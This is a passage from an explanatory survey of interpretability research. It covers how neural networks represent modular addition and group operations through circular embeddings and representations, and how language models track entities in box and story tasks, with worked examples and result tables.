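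sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every candidate answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This last step is linear in the two quantities from the previous step, so the output weights can compute it. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the embedding places 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1 on the circle. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.62, so the margin is small. Adding the scores from other frequencies widens the margin, because each frequency puts different numbers next to each other.

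| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequencies k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are only three distinct frequencies. When all three are used, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

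For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explain why so few are enough in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to score the right answer clearly above the others grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies for p = 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

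### Evidence from the weights

To find the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues wrote the embedding as a sum of waves over the numbers 0 to 112. Only six frequencies contributed appreciably, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the hidden layer to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Subtracting these directions left less than 0.55% of the weights' original size.

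The researchers then measured the hidden layer's activity along the ten directions. In each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) for the corresponding frequency explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, which number about 1.4 million, one for each pair and candidate answer.

Regular patterns in the weights could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also removed and replaced parts of the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency described the unit's activity well. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the hidden layer's activity along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing those directions and keeping everything else raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse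 than giving every answer the same probability. Removing any one key frequency from the scores did substantial damage, while removing any other frequency did none.

The network's training also shows that it did not need the circles to answer the questions it had seen. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. To find out what changed during the delay, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the terms in a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should hardly hurt a network that has only memorised.

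For the first 1,400 passes, the measures indicated pure memorisation. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs hardly moved. The network was evidently building the algorithm thousands of passes before its answers to test pairs improved. The test loss fell only afterwards, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. Computing either measure requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a network will suddenly generalise.

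### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. This algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which attention can do. For p = 59, Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention was the same for every input, so it could only add the two embeddings before the hidden layer. The second network also learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different method, which they call "pizza".

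The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

where E(a) is the point for a. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The angle of the line is half the angle it needs, and the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values take care of both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for c becomes approximately

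|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is a side effect that depends on the difference between a and b, which is irrelevant to the answer. When p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.62 for the pair 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3, which are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. With k = 2, the factor for 0 and 3 is 0.90, so a second circle can compensate where the first is weak.

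When Zhong and colleagues cut the embedding of the constant-attention network down to one circle, the formula with the extra factor explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. As the amount of attention increased, networks switched fairly abruptly from one method to the other, and wider networks switched at higher amounts of attention.

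Using a strict criterion, Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of their deeper ones. They also found networks that arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, but left these for later study. Some networks may have just missed the cutoff, but the task evidently doesn't force a network to use clean circles.

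Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined what the hidden units receive before the ReLU. For a unit with frequency k, this is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ = ψ in every unit, the units with that frequency receive only the sum of the two points, which is the pizza method's input and fills a disc. If the phases are independent, the units receive both points separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. Under these conditions, the units never receive the clock's ready-made angle for a + b.

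Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one classified as a clock and one as a pizza. Both published networks had the disc, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the input to units of a given frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. If so, most of the multiplication takes place in the ReLU units, and much less of it takes place in attention than in the clock account.

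This conclusion does little to weaken the evidence from the weights, because the ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found come after the ReLU, where the hidden layer does contain the angle for a + b. But the two kinds of network still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the right answer's score was of a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant difference in how the phases lined up.

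Whether there are one or two algorithms therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues include very little, so their description fits both clocks and pizzas. In it, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network picks the number that all the sets share. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 together determine a number from 0 to 90.

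### How the frequencies win

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the circles form. It studies a network without attention, trained with p = 23, that adds the two inputs and passes the sum through 512 hidden units. After training, each unit had settled on one of the 11 frequencies, and all 11 were in use. The wave in a unit's output weights had twice the phase of the wave in its input weights.

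He and colleagues compare the result to a majority vote. Each unit's contribution contains a term that is highest at the right answer and other terms that depend on the unit's own phase. When the phases of the units in a frequency group are spread evenly, these other terms cancel. The sum is then highest at the right answer, although no single unit identifies it.

One error remains even with a perfect spread of phases. For units that square their input, which are easier to analyse than ReLU units, the side effect of the pizza method appears as a squared factor:

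cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

Summed over all frequencies, the scores peak at a + b, with smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. In the example with 3 and 5, the right answer, 1, scores 1.25. The false peaks at 6 and 3 each score 0.375, and all other answers score −0.5. The right answer still has the highest score, but by a margin of 0.875 instead of 3.5.

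The researchers then replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. With the absolute value or the square, every answer was still right. With the identity function, which makes the network linear, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about the same as guessing among 23 answers. This agrees with the argument that linear predictors can learn nothing about the sum.

He and colleagues explain the choice of frequencies as a lottery. A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. In training, a frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if its input and output phases are already close to the two-to-one relation. A small lead grows quickly until one frequency dominates the unit. They prove this for a simplified case with squaring units and small starting weights. The symmetry of the table would also lead us to expect it, because the full table doesn't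 favor any frequency, so the choice must depend on something else.

A network's design affects how many frequencies it learns. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all of them, as He and colleagues' network did. Adding another layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to roughly the logarithm of the modulus.

He and colleagues also reproduced grokking by training on 75% of the pairs. They divide grokking into memorisation and two stages of generalisation. In the first generalisation stage, test loss fell sharply while the weights were still growing, whereas in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights began shrinking well before test loss fell. Weight decay matters in both accounts, but whether the weights start shrinking before test loss falls seems to depend on the set-up.

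### Different tables, different codes

If the circles come from the table of answers, changing the table should change the circles, even if the tokens stay the same. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) tests this with modular multiplication. Earlier studies of this task had assumed the order suited to addition. They found that the trained networks use all the ordinary frequencies, which suggested a different and less intelligible algorithm.

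Under multiplication, the nonzero numbers also form a circle, but in a different order. For p = 7, starting with 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Two numbers can be multiplied by adding their positions on this circle. If 1 is at position 0, then 3 is at position 1 and 5 is at position 5. These positions add up to 6, a full turn back to 1, so the product of 3 and 5 is 1. The network has learned to multiply by adding on this circle, and its embedding again uses only a few frequencies when the numbers are taken in this order.

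The form of the inputs seems to matter less. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that received the numbers to be added as pictures. It finds that the model also learned periodic features and combined them using the same trigonometric identities.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, went beyond numbers. Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members, where the grouping of successive combinations doesn't matter, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians study groups through representations, which assign a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining members. (This is a different meaning of the word from the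 one used for neural networks.) For modular addition, one such representation assigns to a the rotation

ρ(a) = ( cos(wa) −sin(wa) ; sin(wa) cos(wa) ),

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Each frequency is a separate representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do the same for any group: they turn a and b into matrices, multiply them, and score each c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when the product is the matrix that changes nothing, which happens at the right answer. For rotations, it is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), the score from modular addition.

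They trained a network on the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which form a group called S₅. Given two rearrangements, the network must find the single one that has the same effect as performing both in succession. Unlike in modular addition, the order of the two matters. Two of the group's basic representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One is the sign, which records whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. When they removed the standard representation's matrix for the combined rearrangement from the hidden layer, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55.

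Networks trained on six other groups also fitted the scheme, each with representations of its own group. The choice and number of representations varied with the random starting weights. In 50 runs on S₅, networks most often used two representations, typically the sign and the standard one. They did not reliably use the simplest representations.

### The same network, another explanation

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S₅ but reached a different conclusion: they found no need for matrix multiplication. In their account, the hidden units sort rearrangements into cosets, the equal-sized classes into which a smaller group inside S₅ divides it. For example, all the rearrangements that move the fifth object to the second place form a coset.

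One of their units tests whether two successive rearrangements move an object from place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first moves the object to the same place from which the second moves an object to place 1. The unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the number for the first rearrangement's place from the number for the second's. The result is zero if the places match. Otherwise it is positive or negative, and the network needs another ReLU unit with the signs reversed to detect the negative results. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify any rearrangement of five objects.

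Stander and colleagues worked hard to find out why the two explanations differed, and they came away pessimistic about how confident researchers can be even in such a simple setting. As with the exclusive-or networks of Méloux and colleagues, researchers found evidence for two explanations in the same kind of network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that partly reconciles the explanation based on representations with the one based on cosets. In the standard representation of S₅, each rearrangement's matrix shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in the same way that the rearrangement shuffles five objects. The hidden units use these vectors, so a unit that compares two of them both works with a representation and sorts rearrangements into cosets.

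Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation. Trying every input gives a network's accuracy, but a correct and reasonably complete explanation should make it possible to prove a lower bound on that accuracy with less computation. Using their combined explanation, they could prove a bound about three times faster than they could try every input. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on S₅, but lower for the rest. They could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone.

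### What the network adds to the table

In modular addition, a probe could easily have misled researchers about the circles. The position of a on a circle, cos(wa), is a linear function of the one-hot input, because a weighted sum can assign any value to each token. Nanda and colleagues' network embeds 113 tokens in 128 dimensions, so even with random weights, a linear probe trained on all the tokens could recover all 56 circles perfectly. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's proposed definition, the circles in the embedding are not learned.

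The evidence that training shaped the embedding is that it contains little apart from a few circles, whereas random vectors would contain all frequencies to a similar degree. A probe could have detected this difference only if the researchers had trained it on some numbers and tested it on others, because the random vector for one number gives no information about the vector for another.

The angle of the sum counts as learned, because a linear function of the hidden layer gives cos(w(a + b)) and no linear function of the input does. It doesn't count as emergent, because the sum is the answer, and anyone who knows the answer c can look up cos(wc). The embedding's circles are emergent, because the answer 1 doesn't reveal that the inputs were 3 and 5, but they are not learned.

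The difference, a − b, meets both conditions. It isn't a linear function of the input, the answer doesn't determine it, and a hidden unit that receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) responds to both the difference and the sum. But the network performs better without it. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the terms in a + b in the formulas for the hidden units, the loss fell by 77%. In pizza networks, the difference changes how far the right answer scores above the others, so it affects the output but doesn't help with the task.

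The causal condition is well supported for the sum. Ten directions in the hidden layer are enough for the network to do its task, and it fails without them, so the angles of the sum nearly determine the output. The experiments removed parts of the network or replaced them with formulas. None set the sum to a wrong value to see whether the answer changed to match, which is how the Othello edits tested discs. Such an edit would very probably change the answer, because the scores depend on little else.

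The inputs are one-hot tokens, so the order of the numbers appears only in the table of answers, not in any single input. The network learns this order from part of the table, 30% in the main experiment, and can then fill in the rest. Language models trained on text also develop periodic codes for numbers, but word statistics could explain those. That explanation is ruled out here because the network is trained only on one-hot tokens and a table of sums. Neither the inputs nor the table determines which frequencies the network uses, or which representations it uses for other groups, and these choices vary from one run to the next.

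## Entity states in text: what is tracked and what is looked up

The answer to a question about a story may depend on everything that has happened to an object since its first mention, and the text often doesn't state the outcome. If a chest holds only a key and someone takes it out, readers understand that the chest is now empty. Researchers call this entity tracking. A language model could keep a running record of where everything is, or it could keep no record and search the text when asked a question.

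Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster devised the box task in 2023 to test this. The input describes the contents of seven boxes and lists up to 12 operations, and the model has to give the contents of one box. A smaller puzzle of the same kind begins with a coin in Box 0, a spoon in Box 1 and a candle in Box 2. Three operations follow, and the model has to complete the final sentence, "Box 1 contains the".

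| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | What a search for Box 1 finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | coin | spoon | candle | spoon in |
| Put the map into Box 1. | coin | spoon, map | candle | map in |
| Remove the spoon from Box 1. | coin | map | candle | spoon out |
| Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | map, coin | candle | coin in |

The three middle columns are the running record. A reader who keeps it can answer a question about any box at any time. A reader can instead wait until the question names Box 1, search the text for the spoon, the map and the coin, and then cross out the spoon. This reader never works out that Box 0 is empty or that Box 1 once held both the spoon and the map. Both methods give "map and coin", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a model used.

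### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, made an influential early case for a running record. They studied BART and T5, two language models in which an encoder turns a whole text into vectors and a decoder generates a continuation from them. They trained the models further on two kinds of text. Alchemy describes some beakers of coloured liquid and then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the liquids. TextWorld records a player's moves in a text adventure. The models only had to predict how the text continued.

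The researchers then trained linear probes to read the final state of each beaker or object from the encoder's vectors for the words that mention it. The table gives the percentage of individual beakers or objects, and of whole situations, for which the probes got every fact right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, each beaker | Alchemy, complete | TextWorld, each object | TextWorld, complete |
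|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most beakers in Alchemy end up as they began, so the probes' 75.5% accuracy is only 12.8 points higher than ignoring the instructions and predicting no change. Kim and Schuster later objected that trivial cases accounted for most of the reported accuracy. The results for complete situations are harder to dismiss, because predicting no change never gets one right in Alchemy. But the probes recovered only one in seven from T5's vectors. T5 had learned most of what the probes found from ordinary text. The probes scored 74.1% on beakers with a T5 model that lacked the further training, and 62.8% with a model that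 had only the further training.

In Alchemy, the probes could read a beaker's final state from the words that describe the beaker at the start, most accurately from the colour word. They did hardly better than guessing the most common state when they used words about a different beaker. The state was much less localised in TextWorld, where the probes scored only one to three points lower when they read an object's state from the mention of another object.

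The result for Alchemy is possible only because the encoder processes the whole text at once, so the vector for "the second beaker" in the opening description can reflect an instruction at the end. GPT and Llama models process text from left to right, so their vector for a word cannot reflect anything that comes after it. Any record of a changed state in these models would have to be in the vectors for later words.

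Li and colleagues also edited the encoder's output for computer-generated Alchemy texts. They took two texts with the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They replaced the second beaker's vectors in the first text with those from the second text. No text had produced this mixture, which should represent both beakers as empty, so they checked whether the decoder's next instruction made sense in that state. With T5, 75.4% of instructions did, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. With BART, the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

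The decoder therefore uses whatever those vectors contain about the beaker. But they may contain the information that someone drained all of the beaker's contents, instead of the information that it is empty. This is another form of the token-record objection from the program experiments.

### Linking objects to boxes

Before a model can update the contents of a box, it has to link each object to the right box. The words alone can't do this, because the same words would occur if the coin and the spoon changed places. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied the problem with short texts that place one person in the capital of France, for example, and another in the capital of Thailand. They found that models mark each pair with its own code, which they call a binding ID. For pair number k, with person e and country a, the activations are approximately

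f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where f depends on the word and b on the pair's place in the order of mention. Asked about a person, the model retrieves the country with the matching code.

If this is right, exchanging the codes should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between b_A(0) and b_A(1) by averaging over many texts. They then exchanged two countries' codes by adding this difference to one country's activation and subtracting it from the other's. The accuracy of a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the people's codes as well brought it back to at least 97%, and random vectors had almost no effect. The code also stays with the activation, whatever its position. The answers barely changed when the researchers altered the model's position information as if the two countries had changed places in the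 text.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how LLaMA-7B answers the box task when there are no operations. They found 72 attention heads that were enough to match the complete model's accuracy. With all other heads fixed at their average output, the model was still right 66% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. Some of these heads pass on the position of the correct object, and others use that position to find the object and copy it. The researchers took the position heads' outputs from a run in which the answer was the third object and inserted them into a run on another text, with a question about its first box. The model tended to answer with the third object of the new text. In the puzzle, the same edit would produce "candle".

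In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) later tested nine models and found that position alone is not enough for long lists. The position signal works well at the beginning and end of a list but spreads over neighbouring entries in the middle. In the middle of a 20-entry list, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. The models can also search for the entity in the question and retrieve whatever is bound to it, or follow a pointer to the answer word itself. The pointer is necessary in sentences such as "the spoon is in Box 1". Because the model processes text from left to right, its activation for "spoon" cannot contain the box number that follows, so a search for Box 1 cannot match it. A formula that combines all three mechanisms reproduced the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

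Binding codes meet the causal condition about as clearly as the Othello board does, but they are much weaker evidence of tracking because the text states every answer. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, separate out the boxes that no operation affects, because copying from the opening description is enough to get them right. A code can also be out of date. After someone removes the spoon from Box 1, the link between the two is still a correct reading of the first sentence, but it no longer describes what is in the box.

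### One box or all of them

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when operations do change the boxes. Their main model was Code Llama 13B, an older model trained heavily on computer code, and they repeated many tests on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, also an older model.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activation at "the", the last word before the answer. One set covered the whole record. For each of the 100 objects in the dataset, a probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, or "not present". Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. On objects mentioned in the text, the probes for the whole record stayed below 0.3 at every layer of Code Llama, while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9. Probes on other words in the question, or on the full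 stop just before it, did worse. A third kind of probe could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained a list of objects but did not sort them by box.

These two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing gives about 0.12 with eight options and 0.5 with two. And if the objects were spread evenly over seven boxes, a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues give more informative figures in an appendix. The best probes for the queried box found 63% of the objects in it, and 57% of the objects the probes placed there were actually there. That is far better than guessing, but short of the near-perfect accuracy that 0.9 suggests.

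The model might also scatter a running record across the text, storing a box's new contents in the sentence for each operation that affects it. To check this, the researchers probed the box numbers in those sentences. In Code Llama, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. In Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%. But these probes used only the last layer, and the model can't use that layer's output when it processes later words. A record meant for later use would have to be available in an earlier layer, so these results are weaker evidence against a scattered record than they seem.

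Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model instead works through the operations layer by layer after it has processed the question. If it did, the contents of Box 1 in the puzzle would go from spoon to spoon and map, then to map, and finally to map and coin, and probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. But probes could read the earlier contents at about the same layers as the final contents, though less accurately, as one would expect if they succeeded only because the old and new contents overlap. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel once it has the question.

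Code Llama does the task poorly, which limits what we can conclude from its failure to keep a record. It listed exactly the right contents for at most 29% of non-empty boxes, depending on how many operations had affected the box. After a single operation, it reached 91% when the prompt included two worked examples and 29% without them, and the probing experiments left them out. The layer tests partly address this problem because they used only examples that the model had answered correctly. But a model that does the task well might keep a better record.

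### A tag that removes too much

Tang and colleagues found that Code Llama processes a sentence that puts an object into a box much as it processes the opening description. It uses partly different attention heads for the two, but transmits the object's position in the same directions of the residual stream. When an object is removed, the model has to keep the object's name out of its answer even though the text mentions it twice.

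Adding a sentence such as "Remove the spoon from Box 1" raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the spoon's score least, so the spoon fell behind the others. This also happened, less strongly, when the question was about another box. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish objects that were absent from a box, present in it or removed from it, and erased the information the probes had found from one activation at a time. Erasing it at the word "spoon" in the removal sentence brought the spoon back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not, even though the probes detected removal more accurately there.

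So the model uses a tag on the object that doesn't specify a box. This tag is close to a distinction already in the input, since the spoon gets it for appearing after "Remove the". The tag is enough in the original task because each object occurs only once and nobody puts a removed object back.

The tag should cause errors when two boxes contain the same kind of object. Suppose Box 0 contains a coin, and Box 1 contains a coin and a spoon. After "Remove the coin from Box 0", Box 1 still contains both. On 300 texts of this kind, Code Llama wrongly left out the second coin 56% of the time and Llama 27%. The researchers then erased the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence. At the best layer for each model, this restored the missing object in 73% and 74% of the failures. This suggests that the tag caused most of these errors, although Code Llama often leaves out objects for other reasons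 too.

The tag can only be part of the mechanism. If the text removes an object from one box and then puts it into another, an object with a permanent tag should stay missing. Code Llama left the object out 62% of the time, but the larger model, Llama, did so only 1% of the time, so Llama has some way of letting a later operation override an earlier one.

### Rearranging three objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, got a different result with a task whose operations never name an object. They trained models to follow sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and to output the objects' order after every step. Most of the models started from the 160-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on text.

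The boxes from the puzzle can illustrate the three-object version if each operation swaps the contents of two boxes.

| Operation | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | spoon | candle |
| Swap Boxes 0 and 1 | spoon | coin | candle |
| Swap Boxes 1 and 2 | spoon | candle | coin |
| Swap Boxes 0 and 2 | coin | candle | spoon |
| Swap Boxes 0 and 1 | candle | coin | spoon |

Searching the text for "Box 1" or "coin" will not find the answer, because the contents of Box 1 depend on what was in the other boxes at each swap. A network that went through the table row by row would need 100 layers for 100 operations. The same difficulty keeps Othello-GPT from replaying a game.

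The models learned one of two faster methods. The associative method combines operations before applying them. The first two swaps together move everything down one box, with the contents of Box 0 going to Box 2. The last two are different swaps but have the same combined effect. Moving everything down twice puts the candle in Box 0, the coin in Box 1 and the spoon in Box 2, as in the table. Each layer doubles the number of operations combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 operations.

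The other method first finds the parity of the swaps, meaning whether their number is even or odd. An even number of swaps, such as four, can produce only three of the six possible orders of three objects: the starting order and the two in which every object has moved round by one or two boxes. The network can compute parity in its early layers by counting the swaps, and then uses something like the associative method to choose among the remaining orders.

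Both probes and patching support this account. The share of final orders that a linear probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first operation in a sequence, then restored the original activations for a stretch at the beginning. They had to restore exponentially longer stretches at deeper layers to get the original answer back, as expected if each layer doubled the reach. In models that used the parity method, a probe could read the parity several layers before the order itself, and some early attention heads attended mainly to operations equivalent to an odd number of swaps. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Models with the associative method generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

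The model clearly learned the order of the objects, and the patching shows that it uses the activations that lead to that order. The order is not emergent, because training required the model to output it after every operation. The combined effect of the third and fourth swaps would be a better candidate for an emergent variable, since it appears in no output. But the probes only looked for the resulting order and its parity, so the evidence for such combinations comes from the pattern of patching results. Li and colleagues warn that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

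### Why one model computes the state and another searches

Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from whether the instruction names the object being moved. "Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1" names both the coin and its destination, so a model can find the coin without knowing what happened earlier. An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes doesn't name the objects, so the model can't look them up in the same way. This fits with Othello-GPT, which tracks the state of the board although its input never names the discs that a move flips.

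The tasks also differ in whether the order of operations affects the result, which may matter as much. Exchanging "Put the map into Box 1" and "Remove the spoon from Box 1" leaves the result unchanged, so a model can collect these operations in parallel, but exchanging the first two swaps gives a different arrangement. The permutation models were also trained to output every intermediate order over 100 steps, whereas nothing in training required Code Llama to have the contents of all seven boxes ready.

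The two sets of probes are hard to compare. In the associative method, the activation at the last operation contains the combined effect of the last two operations, then the last four, and so on. It never contains the earlier arrangements one after another, so the test for earlier states in earlier layers would probably fail on these models too. Their earlier arrangements are at earlier positions in the sequence, where Tang and colleagues' evidence is weakest.

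Changing the wording of the box task would test the role of names more directly. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses a version with 32 operations and trains models to output the contents of all boxes. In its harder form, move instructions never name the objects being moved. After an instruction such as "move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", finding what is in Box 1 also requires finding what Box 0 contained at that moment. The paper argues that such chains are harder for a standard transformer. If names remove the need for a record, probes should find more of a record in models trained on this harder form.

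### Stories for people and small models

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the numbered boxes with short stories about people tidying their rooms. The simplest stories have one object in one place, and the hardest have four objects and four places. The question is always where a particular object ended up. They tested 48 people on all but the hardest level, giving them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

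When people chose between two answers, their accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on the hardest ones they saw. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later picks the object up from the right place and one in which the character picks it up from the wrong place. Pythia models improved from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached human-level accuracy at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion weights made almost no errors at any level of difficulty. But the Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to name the place, so the claim about small models depends on the comparison of continuations.

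Replacing the objects with invented words or implausible things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models probably did not rely on which objects usually go where. They could still have favoured places that the story had already mentioned. In the researchers' example for the second level, a wallet goes from a bag to a box. Both continuations mention the bag, but the correct one also mentions the box, while the wrong one mentions a basket that is not in the story, so a model that simply favours repeated words would get this right.

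All of this evidence is behavioural. Drożdż and Heilbron did not examine activations, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results which method the models use. In their published examples, every move names both the object and its new place, so a model can always answer by finding the last sentence that moves the object. People apparently had to answer from memory after the story disappeared, whereas a transformer can still attend to every word.

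## Hidden states and player skill: variables the input does not determine

The text of the box task determines where every object is, and the record of an Othello game determines the colour of every disc. The input does not determine other variables, such as a chess player's skill. Thirty good moves suggest a strong player, but a weak player having a good day could have made the same ones. A network can at most compute the probability of each skill level from the moves.

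Those probabilities have correct values. Anyone who knows how often players of each level make each kind of move can calculate them from the record of the game. Researchers use the term "belief state" for this probability distribution over the hidden possibilities, given everything observed so far, without implying that a mind is involved.

### Updating a belief

The standard setting for studying beliefs is a hidden Markov process. At each step, the process emits a symbol and then moves to its next state, both with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but never the states.

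Suppose there are two states, A and B. The process emits the symbol 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and otherwise emits 0. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who knows these numbers but has seen no symbols gives A a probability of 0.5. If the first symbol is 1, Bayes's rule weights each state by the probability it gave to that symbol:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

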